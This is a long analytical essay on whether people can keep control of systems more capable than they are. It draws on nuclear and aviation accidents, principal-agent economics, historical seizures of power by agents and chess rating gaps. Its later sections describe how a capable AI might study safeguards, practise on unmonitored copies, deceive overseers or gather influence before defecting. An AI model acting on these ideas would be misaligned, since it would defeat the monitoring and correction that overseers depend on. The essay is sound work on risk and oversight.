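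The second crash, of an Ethiopian Airlines aircraft on 10 March 2019, killed 157 people and led to the grounding of every MAX, according to HeraldNet's *Lion Air crash report points to Boeing, pilots, maintenance*. Its causes are more disputed. AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure* reports that Ethiopia's investigators blamed repeated MCAS commands following false sensor data. The American investigators at the NTSB replied that Boeing had sent information about MCAS to all operators four months before the crash, and they thought the crew could have recovered by following the existing procedures. But Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* notes that regulators had required only that pilots receive written instructions, not formal training. The crew did cut the power to the tail's motor, but by then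 they were flying too fast to move the tail by hand, and they appear to have switched the power back on. The crew could overrule MCAS, but the method worked well only if they used it early.

At Three Mile Island, operators overrode an automatic system that was acting correctly, while the pilots in the two 737 MAX crashes could not override one that was acting wrongly for long enough. A rule giving the automatic system final control would have prevented the first accident, and a rule giving people final control might have prevented the other two, but neither rule is enough if people can't tell when the system is wrong.

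### Ashby's law of requisite variety

The psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby, a pioneer in the study of control systems, described this problem in general terms in his 1956 book *An Introduction to Cybernetics*. His law of requisite variety relates the number of things that can go wrong to the number of ways a controller can respond.

Suppose the current carries a ferry past its berth by a whole number of metres from 0 to 7, which makes eight possible disturbances. The skipper has only two responses, doing nothing or moving back 4 metres.

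| Distance past the berth | Final position after doing nothing | Final position after moving back 4 m | Better response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −4 | Do nothing |
| 1 | 1 | −3 | Do nothing |
| 2 | 2 | −2 | Do nothing |
| 3 | 3 | −1 | Do nothing |
| 4 | 4 | 0 | Move back |
| 5 | 5 | 1 | Move back |
| 6 | 6 | 2 | Move back |
| 7 | 7 | 3 | Move back |

By choosing well, the skipper can reduce eight final positions to four (0, 1, 2 and 3), but no strategy can reduce them to three. Each column contains eight different numbers, so any one final position can occur at most twice, once for each response. Eight disturbances therefore lead to at least 8 ÷ 2 = 4 outcomes. In general, with D disturbances, R responses and O outcomes,

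O ≥ D/R, or equivalently log O ≥ log D − log R.

To bring the ferry to exactly the same place every time, the skipper would need eight responses.

The law assumes that, for any given response, different disturbances lead to different outcomes. Good design can make this false. If the gangway can reach the quay from any of the four final positions, passengers can get off wherever the ferry stops. The containment building at Three Mile Island worked similarly. Many different things could go wrong with the core, but most would have had much the same effect outside, and the operators did not have to understand them for the building to work.

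The skipper must also be able to see how far the ferry has drifted. Someone who acts only on a gauge with two readings can use at most two responses, however many buttons there are. The operators at Three Mile Island could have stopped the leak by closing the backup valve, but the panel light looked the same whether the relief valve was closed or stuck open, so it gave them no reason to do so. Similarly, MCAS received the same reading whether the nose was too high or the sensor was faulty. Boeing's redesign compares both sensors, which reveals a fault when they disagree, though not which sensor is wrong. It keeps MCAS off in that case and normally lets it act only once per event. American regulators allowed the MAX to fly again in November 2020.

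Ashby's formula counts responses, not intelligence. A power switch has only two settings, yet it may be enough if all that matters is whether a system is running. The law therefore does not prove that people cannot control a superintelligence, but it does mean that they would need either enough distinct responses to its behaviour or an environment in which most of that behaviour makes no important difference.

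### Complexity and automation

The sociologist Charles Perrow wrote a paper on Three Mile Island for the commission and developed it into *Normal Accidents* (1984). He argued that serious accidents are inevitable in some systems because they are both complex, meaning that their parts interact in ways nobody expects, and "tightly coupled", meaning that one failure quickly leads to the next with little slack in between. A university is complex, but a cancelled lecture rarely disrupts the rest of it, while a dam is tightly coupled but fairly simple. A nuclear plant is both, and each new safety device adds another part that can fail or mislead the operators.

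Perrow also thought such systems make contradictory demands on their operators. People on the spot need to think for themselves because the systems are complex, but they also need to respond immediately, as drilled, because the systems are tightly coupled. At Three Mile Island, the operators followed their training to avoid overfilling the system when they needed to question that training. Perrow recommended abandoning nuclear power but thought aviation was worth keeping and improving.

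The accident's history is awkward for Perrow's theory. In September 1977 the same kind of valve had stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer. The water level in the pressurizer rose there too, and the operators also interfered with the injection of water. They did no serious damage, because the reactor was at only 9 per cent power and they closed the backup valve after about 20 minutes. Thirteen months before Three Mile Island, an engineer at the manufacturer warned that the same mistake could be disastrous at full power. People at the regulator and another utility gave similar warnings, but no new instructions reached the operators at Three Mile Island. The sociologist Andrew Hopkins argued in 2001 that the accident was therefore not a "normal accident" in Perrow's sense.

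The Lion Air crash had an even closer precedent, in the same aircraft the night before. In both cases an earlier crew had met the fault and survived it, but the people who next encountered it had not learned what they needed to know. This points to poor communication more than to unforeseeable complexity. Complexity may still have contributed, since an organisation that receives thousands of warnings has to work out which are important.

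Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied industrial operators, identified a different weakness in her 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*. Designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, then leave people to handle whatever they could not automate, including unexpected failures. Operators who rarely do the work by hand lose the skill, and even motivated people struggle to watch a quiet display for more than about half an hour. The most reliable automation may require the most training because its operators get so little practice. Boeing's safety case relied on a procedure that pilots were supposed to know by heart, but their MAX training did not review it.

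Bainbridge noticed another difficulty that matters more as the capability gap grows. If a computer does a job because it makes decisions faster or better than a person can, the person watching it cannot check each decision as it happens and can at best judge whether the results look acceptable. Judging results was good enough for many of the factories she studied, where a bad result often showed up soon and could be corrected.

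### How flying and nuclear power became safer

Despite these weaknesses, both industries have become very safe. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology calculated that about one passenger died for every 13.7 million who boarded a commercial flight between 2018 and 2022, a period that includes both MAX crashes. The figure was one in 350,000 between 1968 and 1977. The International Air Transport Association counted seven fatal accidents in 40.6 million flights in 2024. Bad years still occur, and in June 2025 a single Air India crash killed 260 people.

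The record for nuclear power is much smaller. Power reactors worldwide have operated for about 20,000 reactor-years, with three accidents that destroyed large parts of a core, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. American plants had completed a little over 400 reactor-years before Three Mile Island and have completed more than 4,000 since without another core melting. At the earlier rate, about ten more cores would have melted since then, although a rate based on one accident is very uncertain. Our World in Data estimates that nuclear power causes about 0.03 deaths per terawatt-hour of electricity, including those from Chernobyl and Fukushima, compared with about 25 for coal, mostly from air pollution.

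Redundancy is one reason. An airliner can fly on one engine, and a reactor has several ways to cool its core. If two independent backups each fail once in a thousand uses, both fail once in a million. But the calculation is wrong when one event can disable both. At Fukushima in 2011, a single tsunami flooded most of the backup generators.

Incident reporting is another way to keep complex technology under control. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report mistakes and near misses confidentially to a system run by NASA, usually with protection from penalties. After Three Mile Island, the American nuclear industry set up an institute to inspect plants and circulate lessons from their failures. The night before the Lion Air crash, a different crew saved the same aircraft by cutting power to the tail's motor. Their report was incomplete, so neither the mechanics in Jakarta nor the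 next crew learned what had worked.

These methods work because most failures are recoverable. Airlines make tens of millions of flights a year, and for every crash there are many cracked parts, false warnings and missed instructions that hurt nobody. When an aircraft does crash, investigators can examine the wreckage and engineers can then change thousands of similar aircraft. With the MAX, that change came too slowly to prevent the Ethiopian crash, but regulators could still ground the whole fleet because an aircraft cannot resist being taken out of service.

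### Applying the same methods to AI

In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI is a tool people can and should remain in control of, and that methods like these can keep advanced AI under control without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. They reject requiring a person to approve every decision, because the approval would become a rubber stamp or the company would lose business to less careful competitors. They prefer safeguards from engineering and computer security, which the table lists alongside more familiar examples.

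| Safeguard | How it could apply to AI | Familiar example |
|---|---|---|
| Audit | Assessors test a system before release and at intervals afterwards | Regulators review an aircraft's design before it carries passengers |
| Monitoring | People watch for unexpected behaviour and step in | A sensor shows a valve's actual position |
| Fail-safe | A system that malfunctions falls back on a safe action | Control rods fall into a reactor when their magnets lose power |
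| Circuit breaker | A system stops automatically when it crosses a threshold | Stock exchanges halt trading after a steep fall |
| Least privilege | A system gets only the access its task requires | A payroll clerk cannot open medical records |
| Formal verification | A proof shows that software meets its specification | Engineers prove that an adder is right for every input |

For tasks that require superhuman speed, such as reactor control, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend narrow automated tools within a system that people control. Three Mile Island partly supports this advice, since the automatic shutdown worked in eight seconds, far faster than any group of people could have decided on it. But MCAS was also a narrow tool within a system under human control, and two crews failed to contain it.

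They also expect organisations to extend trust gradually, so a robot that stole paperclips because its owner had told it to fetch some quickly would fail long before anyone let it make important decisions. This is plausible for faults that appear in small tasks. Other faults may appear only after a system is given more power, and Boeing gave MCAS more power over the tail than the simulator tests had covered. Testing in stages works only if people repeat the tests whenever a system gains new abilities or access.

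In a 2025 reply, *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, Scott Alexander and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, objected that people do not always wait for such tests, since professionals had already begun using chatbots for consequential work without much institutional scrutiny. Other critics point to military use, which Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly leave out of their analysis, and worry that a company racing to build the most capable system may tolerate errors that a careful business would not.

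### Power, tools and intelligence

Like those who explain human dominance by culture, Narayanan and Kapoor attribute the growth of human power to knowledge and technology, and the safeguards are based on this view. They argue that AI systems could become ever more capable without people losing control, as long as people prevented that capability from turning into power. They see this as more promising than aligning a powerful system and then relying on it to behave.

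Critics reply that people needed intelligence to invent the tools, and that an AI system can use tools too. The essay also questions whether AI can usefully be called more intelligent than people working with its help. Critics object that this comparison credits every improvement in AI to the people as well, even if they contribute only their approval.

This view can be tested against two of the essay's predictions, that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading others to act against their own interests. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, by 2026 language models had overtaken the typical member of the public at forecasting but not the best human forecasters. The institute's trend line showed them matching the best forecasters in 2027, so the first prediction looks doubtful. In a 2025 experiment, GPT-4 was more persuasive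 than human opponents in most debates when it had personal information about its opponent. But people give up little by changing their opinion in a debate, so the result does not settle the second prediction.

Even if the critics are right about intelligence, a system needs access and resources to use it. Limiting a system's power is therefore a sensible aim, provided the system cannot get around the limits.

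### Systems that search for gaps

The most serious objection to applying the safety record of reactors and aircraft to AI is that a capable AI system with a goal might look for gaps in its safeguards and choose when and how to exploit them. Some AI agents did this in a simple form in 2026, when they worked around restrictions. Reactors and aircraft don't do this. The valve at Three Mile Island would have stuck open whichever light the operators were watching, and MCAS would have activated whichever pilot was flying.

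The calculation for redundancy shows what changes. Suppose a harmful action succeeds only if two independent safeguards both miss it, and each misses one action in a thousand. A single random fault then gets through with a probability of one in a million. If a system tries a million different actions, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^1,000,000 ≈ 63 per cent.

Now suppose operators notice half of the failed attempts and shut the system down permanently the first time they do. The system's chance of ever succeeding falls to about two in a million, however many attempts it would have made. Noticing attempts and stopping the system can therefore reduce the risk far more than adding another imperfect barrier.

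But this result assumes that the system searches blindly and in view of its operators. A more capable system could first study the safeguards, or practise on an unmonitored copy of them, so its first visible attempt might succeed. It might also find a single flaw that defeated both safeguards, much as a single tsunami defeated multiple safeguards at Fukushima. The probabilities would then depend on how well the system understood its safeguards, and past failure rates would be of little use in estimating them.

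Narayanan and Kapoor call deception an engineering problem. They note that developers can examine a system's internals, use other AI systems to detect deception, and place further defences outside the system. The comparison with reactors is not their only evidence, because several of their methods come from computer security, where defenders have for decades faced opponents who search for gaps. Least privilege, for example, gives each person only the access their job requires, which protects a bank from dishonest clerks as well as careless ones.

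Evidence from computer security is mostly about human attackers, though, whose abilities are similar to the defenders'. With a wider capability gap, safeguards that require overseers to recognise a harmful plan, including most audits and monitoring, are likely to weaken first. A system with no connection to a power grid cannot switch the grid off directly, whether or not anyone understands its plans, but it might still persuade someone to switch the grid off or to give it a connection.

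## Employers, experts and slave soldiers

Computers, reactors and aircraft have no aims of their own, but people who work for others do. A salesperson may want to go home early, and a dentist may want to sell a crown. Such workers often know more about the job than the person paying for it, and some are smarter too. Economists call the party that delegates a task the principal and the one that does it the agent. The principal-agent problem is the difficulty of getting the agent to do what the principal wants.

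### Paying for effort that nobody can see

Suppose a small firm hires a sales agent to win a contract worth $100,000. With little effort, the agent has a 50% chance of success. Hard work raises the chance to 80% but takes time and trouble that the agent values at $3,000. The firm can see whether the customer signs but not how hard the agent worked, so it offers a bonus b for a signed contract and nothing otherwise.

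The agent will work hard if doing so pays at least as well as coasting:

0.8b − 3 ≥ 0.5b, so 0.3b ≥ 3 and b ≥ 10.

The smallest bonus that induces effort is therefore 10. The agent's expected pay is then 0.8 × 10 = 8, which leaves a surplus of 5 after the cost of the effort. A firm that could watch the agent would have to pay only 3. Economists call the extra 5 an agency rent.

Some worthwhile work also never gets done. Hard work costs 3 and adds 0.3 to the chance of success, so it is worthwhile on any contract worth more than 10. But the firm has to pay 8 to induce hard work, so it will offer the bonus only if the contract is worth more than about 27.

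The model assumes that the firm can observe success. Suppose the agent can get any customer to sign, at a cost of 1, by promising things the firm cannot deliver, and the firm finds out only after paying the bonus. Cheating then earns the agent b − 1, which is always more than the 0.8b − 3 from honest work, and a bigger bonus widens the gap. A check before payment helps. With a bonus of 10, a check that catches 40 per cent of bad contracts reduces the payoff from cheating to 0.6 × 10 − 1 = 5, the same as honest work, so any better check makes honesty the agent's best choice. But if a cleverer agent can fool the check nine times out of ten, cheating earns 8.

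The model also assumes that someone can enforce the contract. An agent who could take the 10 from the firm's bank account would not need to earn it.

Real experts do profit from knowing more than their clients. In 2008 the economists Steven Levitt and Chad Syverson compared houses that American estate agents sold for clients with houses the agents owned themselves. After adjusting for differences between the houses, they found that the agents' own sold for nearly 4 per cent more and stayed on the market about ten days longer. An agent typically keeps only one or two per cent of any increase in the price of a client's house, so waiting for a better offer is hardly worthwhile unless the agent owns the house. The clients' loss was limited to a few per cent of the price.

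No contract can cover everything that might happen. A farmer and a buyer may agree on a crop of peas without settling who pays if the peas rot. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares such gaps to those in the goals that developers give AI systems. In *Governing AI Agents*, the legal scholar Noam Kolt (2025) gives the example of a user who tells an AI agent to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The instruction doesn't specify which methods are acceptable, when the agent should ask for consent, or whether it may hire other agents.

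Employers usually handle such gaps by giving people discretion. *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules* (2026) points out that a manager with orders to buy materials at a fixed price would miss savings when prices fell. The paper adds that when a machine can calculate the best decision, owners can replace the manager's discretion with detailed rules that the machine applies. AI could therefore give owners more control over routine decisions, though it would help less with decisions that nobody knows how to reduce to rules.

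### Do smarter agents keep more?

Economists and AI researchers disagree about what this model implies for AI. In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI researcher Paul Christiano describes how people might lose control without a sudden takeover. AI systems become very good at improving whatever people can measure, such as by raising profits or lowering reported crime, but these measures become worse guides to what people want. Investors own ever more valuable companies, but their advisers manipulate them into falsely believing they have influence. Some systems also learn to seek influence. They behave well as long as that helps them, and stop once people could no longer recover from a widespread failure.

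Robin Hanson replied the same year in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*. He took Christiano to mean that more capable agents would extract such large rents that their principals would end up far worse off. Economists have found that agency problems get worse when actions are hidden, results are noisy, agents are hard to replace or agents can coordinate easily. They have not found that smarter agents make these problems worse, other things being equal. Most of their models assume agents who reason perfectly, yet the rents are modest.

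In the sales example, greater ability can raise or lower the rent:

| Sales agent | Smallest bonus | Expected pay | Agent's surplus | Left for the firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 10 | 8 | 5 | 72 |
| Agent who finds hard work half as costly | 5 | 4 | 2.5 | 76 |
| Agent with better chances (0.7 when coasting, 0.95 when working hard) | 12 | 11.4 | 8.4 | 83.6 |

The firm does better with either of the more able agents, as Hanson would expect. But the agent with better chances also takes a larger share of the total, about 9 per cent instead of 6.5, and Christiano's concern is about shares. *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* (Carlier and Davidson, 2020) reports his reply that his scenario does not require enormous rents. In his scenario, ordinary rents would gradually make AI systems richer and more influential as a group, and people would suffer if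 a conflict followed. He compared this to the rise of China, which makes Americans richer in absolute terms unless the two countries come into conflict. Economic models of agency cover how much agents earn but not what they do with it.

After a long search and conversations with several specialists, Carlier and Davidson knew of only two papers in which the principal reasons less well than the agent. In the usual models, both parties reason perfectly, so there is no capability gap. The economist Takuro Yamashita told them that researchers could build models with a weaker principal but had mostly not needed them for the questions they were asking. Economists have not found smarter agents to be more of a problem, but this is weak evidence because they have hardly studied agents who are smarter than their principals.

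Most models also assume that the principal knows everything the agent could do. In an example from Stuart Russell, people ask a machine to make the oceans less acidic, and it invents a catalyst that works, but the reaction uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere. The economist Daniel Garrett told Carlier and Davidson that models in which a principal unknowingly rewards a disastrous action are easy to write, and that this may be why economists have paid them little attention. Hanson answered in the discussion of their review that real principals are often unaware of what their agents could do, so if this mattered a great deal, economists would have had good reason to model it. That is a fair point about ordinary business, where estate agents, for example, have a limited range of tricks that clients can learn about from earlier clients, but nobody has earlier experience with a superintelligence.

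They disagree about competition as well. Carlier and Davidson expect it to limit what AI systems can extract, because developers can copy an AI system far more easily than they can train another expert. A reader, Wei Dai, asked why competition would not remove rents entirely. In the sales example, a rival might offer to work for a bonus of 9, but the firm should refuse because the rival would then get 4.5 from coasting and only 4.2 from working hard. The firm could recover the whole rent by charging 5 for the job in advance, but only if the agent had the money. Competition therefore reduces rents less than one might expect when agents cannot pay in advance.

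Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, objected in *And the AI would have got away with it too, if...* (2019) that Hanson's argument relies on institutions being able to detect and punish abuses by powerful AI agents. Carlier and Davidson reply that people would soon stop using AI systems they could not hold to an agreement. Readers reasonably doubted this, since people might not notice the abuses or might depend on the systems too much to stop using them.

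### Child kings

Hanson asks readers to imagine a twelve-year-old who needs people to manage a fortune or a kingdom. He doubts that the child would be worse off with cleverer managers. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra uses nearly the same example to reach the opposite conclusion. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through inferiority* reproduces her passage, in which an eight-year-old inherits a trillion-dollar company and has to choose someone to run it. He has no adult allies, and candidates who want to rob him can interview as well as honest ones. Hanson's child, unlike Cotra's, can presumably count on courts and advisers.

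History has examples of both outcomes. Louis XIV became king of France at four. Cardinal Mazarin, his chief minister for most of his youth, amassed one of the largest private fortunes in the country, but also won wars for the crown and handed Louis a stronger kingdom. Edward V became king of England in April 1483, at twelve. His uncle Richard, a capable governor whom Edward's father had trusted, became his protector. Richard had taken the throne within three months, and Edward and his younger brother disappeared.

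Mazarin's fortune was a very large agency rent, whereas Richard ended the principal-agent relationship altogether by seizing the throne. How much a principal can lose depends on what the agent is in a position to take, as well as on the agent's ability. Richard was not obviously cleverer than Mazarin, but he was a royal duke with a claim to the throne. No one would have accepted Mazarin, an Italian-born cardinal, as king of France.

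### Advisers and chief executives

Barak and Edelman use Swedish figures to argue that intelligence does not reliably lead to power, since the cleverest people do not run companies. Men who headed firms with at least 250 employees had scored about 0.85 standard deviations above the mean on the army's cognitive tests, and doctors about 1.2. If scores follow a bell curve, the typical firm head did better than about 80 per cent of men, and the typical doctor better than about 88 per cent. Yet the firm heads earned 1.93 million kronor a year, three times as much as the doctors. Barak and Edelman would expect leaders to come from the top 0.1 per cent if processing information quickly were the key to leadership.

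Barak and Edelman compare two ways a company might use a very capable AI system. An AI adviser simulates the effects of a decision and has to explain how the decision would improve something the company can measure, such as market share. People then decide and judge the results. An AI chief executive instead chooses a strategy that spans many years, has no short explanation and may bring benefits only at the end, so the company has to follow it blindly. Barak and Edelman doubt a sensible board would agree to this. They also expect that a firm with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers could keep up with a firm run entirely by AI, because distant events are so hard to predict that extra intelligence helps less.

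The Swedish figures show that people regularly manage specialists who are somewhat cleverer than they are. But the difference between the two groups is only about a third of a standard deviation, or roughly five IQ points, so the figures are weak evidence about a much larger gap. Intelligence also seems to go with running larger organisations, which points the other way. Heads of firms with 10 to 24 employees had scored only 0.4 standard deviations above the mean, while heads of medium-sized firms had scored 0.6. A person's pay depends on the size of the firm and on bargaining power as well as on what the job requires.

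Giving a human leader an AI adviser does not necessarily make the leader easier to control either. *Artificial Intelligence in the Boardroom* (Ferreira and Li, 2026) models chief executives who can consult an AI system privately. In the model, these executives rely less on their boards for expertise, share less information with them and become harder to remove. A person would still run the company, but the board would be less able to supervise that person.

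### A company that works fifty times as fast

Anthony Aguirre's slow chief executive, who lives at one-fiftieth of the company's speed, faces a difficulty that Barak and Edelman's comparison leaves out. For the company, a one-hour meeting lasts more than two days and an eight-hour night lasts nearly 17. A year of the company's work passes in about a week for the executive. As with the fast employee in Aguirre's other example, loyalty does not solve the problem. In a retelling by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, in *Import AI 435* (2025), the staff develop well-meaning ways to work around their boss. In his own summary, Aguirre adds that the company is growing rapidly and that its goals begin to diverge from the executive's.

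A factor of fifty is plausible for AI. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *The Adolescence of Technology* that he expects powerful systems to take in information and act at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, though the physical world may slow them down.

The East India Company faced this problem. Its directors were in London, and in the eighteenth century a letter to India took about six months, so they could wait a year or more for a reply. The directors wanted profits, not expensive wars, and in 1784 Parliament declared that schemes of conquest in India were contrary to the nation's wishes. Richard Wellesley, governor-general from 1798, nevertheless fought several wars and greatly enlarged the Company's territory. He was recalled in 1805, too late to prevent the conquests, and the Company kept most of the land he had taken.

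Slow principals can cope by setting limits in advance. Trustees who meet four times a year can cap what a fund manager may spend between meetings, and a bank can refuse large payments that lack two signatures. Such limits work at the agent's speed only if someone or something equally fast applies them, as the bank's computers do. They would help Aguirre's chief executive prevent particular harms, but not decide how the company should respond to unforeseen events.

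### Giving decisions away

People might also lose control simply because AI makes better decisions. AI Impacts sets out the argument in steps that amount to this:

1. AI systems become much more competent than people at making decisions.
2. People therefore give them most of the decisions in which competence matters.
3. The systems gain further decisions that nobody meant to give them, because they are good at manipulating situations.
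4. With most decisions in the hands of AI systems, people no longer control the future.

People could lose most of their control without a revolt, and even without the third step. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) describes how this might happen in an advertising department. For a year, staff give an AI system detailed descriptions of the advertisements they want. The results are good, so they start telling it to create a new campaign based on past successes, which is quicker. The system ends up in charge of the company's marketing strategy, although nobody decided that it should be.

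Some companies have made the transfer look more dramatic than it is by giving AI systems job titles. *Development of management systems using artificial intelligence systems and machine learning methods* (2025) lists examples, including a Chinese company whose chief executive is an AI system called Tang Yu and an Abu Dhabi company with an AI observer on its board. These titles may be little more than publicity. The observer cannot vote, while a loan-approval program with no title may make thousands of decisions a day.

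Delegation can also leave people less able to take decisions back. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) models an employer who can give a decision either to a person or to an AI system whose choices fit the employer's aims better. A person who won't make the decision has less reason to learn about the options, so the employer may do better to leave the person in charge. An employer who always chooses the better decision-maker may eventually have no staff who could do the job without the AI.

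AI Impacts counters that people do not generally seem to lose power by owning software that is far better than they are at its task. A navigation program chooses every turn, but the driver chooses the destination and can ignore the program's directions. This example would be less reassuring if people also relied on the program to tell them where they wanted to go, or if questioning an AI system's advice would bankrupt a firm.

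A conflict at OpenAI in November 2023 shows how dependence can weaken a formal power, although AI had no part in deciding it. The board had the legal right to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman, and did so. More than 90 per cent of the staff then threatened to leave, and Microsoft, the company's main investor, offered to hire them. Altman was back within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left.

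### The Mamluks

Christiano imagines military leaders who give an order to an automated army and find that it does nothing. Human guards have gone further and killed the rulers they served. Carlier and Davidson suggested such cases when Hanson advised them to look for strange examples in the past, and they thought these cases resembled many AI scenarios more closely than the usual economic models do.

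The rulers of medieval Egypt bought boys, mostly Turks from the steppe north of the Black Sea, and trained them as cavalry. These soldiers were called Mamluks, from an Arabic word for "owned". Their master usually freed them after training, but they stayed in his service. They had no relatives in Egypt and owed their careers to one man, so a sultan could expect them to be more loyal than local nobles with families and estates to protect. Sultan al-Salih Ayyub bought so many that they formed the core of his army.

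Al-Salih died in November 1249, while a French crusade was invading Egypt. His Mamluks helped defeat the crusaders a few months later. Al-Salih's son Turanshah, the new sultan, promoted his own followers and threatened his father's officers. In May 1250 a group of Mamluks killed Turanshah. They put al-Salih's widow, Shajar al-Durr, on the throne, and within months one of their own, Aybak, had married her and become sultan. For a few years he shared the title with a powerless child from the old dynasty. Mamluks ruled Egypt until the Ottomans conquered it in 1517.

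The method of control worked well for al-Salih but failed when he died, because his soldiers were loyal to him and to one another rather than to his family. They had no relatives in Egypt, which kept them out of local politics while he lived but gave them little reason to protect the dynasty afterwards. They had weapons and organisation, and no force in Egypt was strong enough to stop them, so they did not have to be cleverer than Turanshah.

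Al-Salih could have known the danger, since Turkish slave soldiers in Iraq had killed the caliph al-Mutawakkil in 861 and then installed and deposed several of his successors. But a ruler facing rivals and crusaders could not easily do without his best troops. Competing companies and governments might similarly use AI systems they do not fully trust.

Most armies could overpower their governments, and some try. The political scientists Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne have counted nearly 500 attempted coups since 1950, about half of them successful. Most armies still obey most of the time, partly because soldiers come from the society they would have to rule and have families in it. They also depend on civilians for pay, food and ammunition, whereas many Mamluk officers collected revenue directly from land. Above all, an officer who joins a coup that other units oppose may end up in prison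 or dead, so each has to guess what the rest will do.

The outcome of Spain's attempted coup of February 1981 depended on such guesses. About 200 civil guards seized the parliament, and a general sent tanks into the streets of Valencia. Shortly after one in the morning, King Juan Carlos appeared on television in uniform and said that he had ordered the army to defend the constitution. Although he had no more soldiers than before, officers who were still undecided now had reason to think that the others would obey him, and by noon the coup was over. Such a speech would be a poor defence against many copies of one AI system, because each copy might not have to guess what the others would do.

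### Courts, rivals and human nature

In ordinary cases, courts do much to keep people who act for others honest. An estate agent who undersells a house faces few consequences, but one who steals the deposit may go to prison. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes giving AI systems duties like those of professional advisers, including loyalty to their clients, openness about their actions and consent for important decisions. Kolt doubts that the usual incentives, monitoring and penalties will work well on agents that act very fast and for reasons nobody can interpret. A court could instead fine the company that runs the system, which would give the company a reason to control the system but not a method for doing so. Courts also need someone to carry out their judgments. No judge in Cairo could have punished the Mamluks in 1250, because they were the strongest force in the country.

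Rivalry can protect people who know much less than their agents. In an experiment published in 2020, researchers sent a patient with healthy teeth to 180 dentists in Zurich, and 28 per cent recommended a filling he did not need. If dentists' errors are independent, two dentists would both recommend the filling only about 8 per cent of the time, and the patient needs no dental training to notice when they disagree. A second copy of the same AI system would be much less useful, because it would probably give the same wrong advice. Different systems may work together instead of competing. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) notes that AI agents have sometimes withheld information selectively and deceived their overseers, and a company that uses one system to manage others may not see the messages they exchange. Some researchers hope to use rivalry by having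 AI systems debate each other before a human judge.

The third protection, which most economic models leave out, is that people have consciences and reputations, and they get tired, grow old and want to go home. Wellesley commanded a large army thousands of miles from London, yet he gave up his post and sailed back to the country where he had his honours and political career. In 2002 Daniel Nagin and colleagues reported an experiment at call centres whose staff earned more for each donation they claimed to have obtained. The company secretly varied how many doubtful claims it appeared to catch. Some employees cheated more when it seemed to catch fewer, as the sales example predicts, but many did not.

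An AI system may have none of these limits, or it may have learned some human habits from human writing. A reader of Hanson's post describes an experiment in which Steve Phelps and Rebecca Ranson (2023) gave two early language models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, an online shopping task. Both models sometimes overrode the customer's wishes. GPT-4 kept more rigidly to the values from its training, whether or not the customer could see the information it had. Such values might restrain a system when nobody is watching, but they might also be wrong, and the customer could not easily change them.

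Courts and conscience are enough to control most employees and experts. For agents who could defy a court, rivalry among parties of similar strength seems to matter most. Rivalry is also the protection most likely to keep working when agents are far more capable than their principal, because the principal does not have to match their ability. But it works only if the agents do not combine and none of them becomes strong enough to defeat the rest. Edward V had powerful men at court who opposed his uncle Richard, but Richard arrested or executed their leaders within weeks, before they could help the boy.

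## Chess and Go programs that no human can beat

Board games are more useful than cases like Richard's for studying how the size of a capability gap affects control, because players' results provide a measure of the gap. Nobody can measure how much cleverer Richard was than the men who might have stopped him, so cases like his provide little evidence. In ordinary play, the best chess and Go programs have been far ahead of every human for years.

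People nevertheless control these programs as completely as they control other software. If the owner of a chess program closes it in the middle of a game, the program can't resist, because it can only play chess. Games therefore can't show whether people could stop a superintelligence, whose abilities would not be limited to playing games. They do show how people fare when they compete with a much better player, learn from one, or rely on advice they cannot fully check.

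### The Elo scale and the ceiling of chess

Chess players compare their strength with a rating system that the physicist Arpad Elo devised. If a player's rating is d points below the opponent's, the player's expected score is

E = 1/(1 + 10^(d/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½. For a gap of 400 points, this is 1/(1 + 10), or about 9 per cent. For a gap of 700 points, 10^(700/400) is about 56, so the expected score is 1/57, or about 1.7 per cent. Over a hundred games, that might mean three or four draws and no wins. Only the difference between two ratings matters. If everyone's rating rose by 1,000 points, the formula would predict the same results.

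Magnus Vinding uses this scale to challenge a common picture in which all humans have nearly the same ability and AI will soon be far above them. He puts an early beginner at about 300, the highest human rating ever (Magnus Carlsen's) at 2882 and perfect play at about 3600. That places the best human about 2,600 points above the beginner and about 700 below perfect play. Computers also took more than four decades to get from their first wins against novices to Deep Blue's defeat of the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, even though computing power grew about a million-fold over that period.

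If a player rated 2800 drew one game in fifty against a perfect opponent and lost the rest, the perfect opponent's rating would be about 3600. The player would score half a point from fifty games, or 1 per cent, which corresponds to a rating gap of about 800 points. The computer scientist and chess master Kenneth Regan reached a similar figure by relating players' ratings to the size of their mistakes and extrapolating to a player who makes none. In *truth from zero* (2017), he acknowledged that many people considered his ceiling of 3500 to 3600 too low.

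Current programs seem to prove those people right. *Stockfish 18 for STC Rating List*, a February 2026 list for ordinary chess, rated even the fifth-place program at 3722. *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026) rated Stockfish 18 at 3829 on one list and 4093 on another, both for chess with shuffled starting positions. Stockfish's developers say version 19 is up to 44 points stronger. But these ratings come from games between programs, so a 3829 on these lists may not be equivalent to a 3829 among humans.

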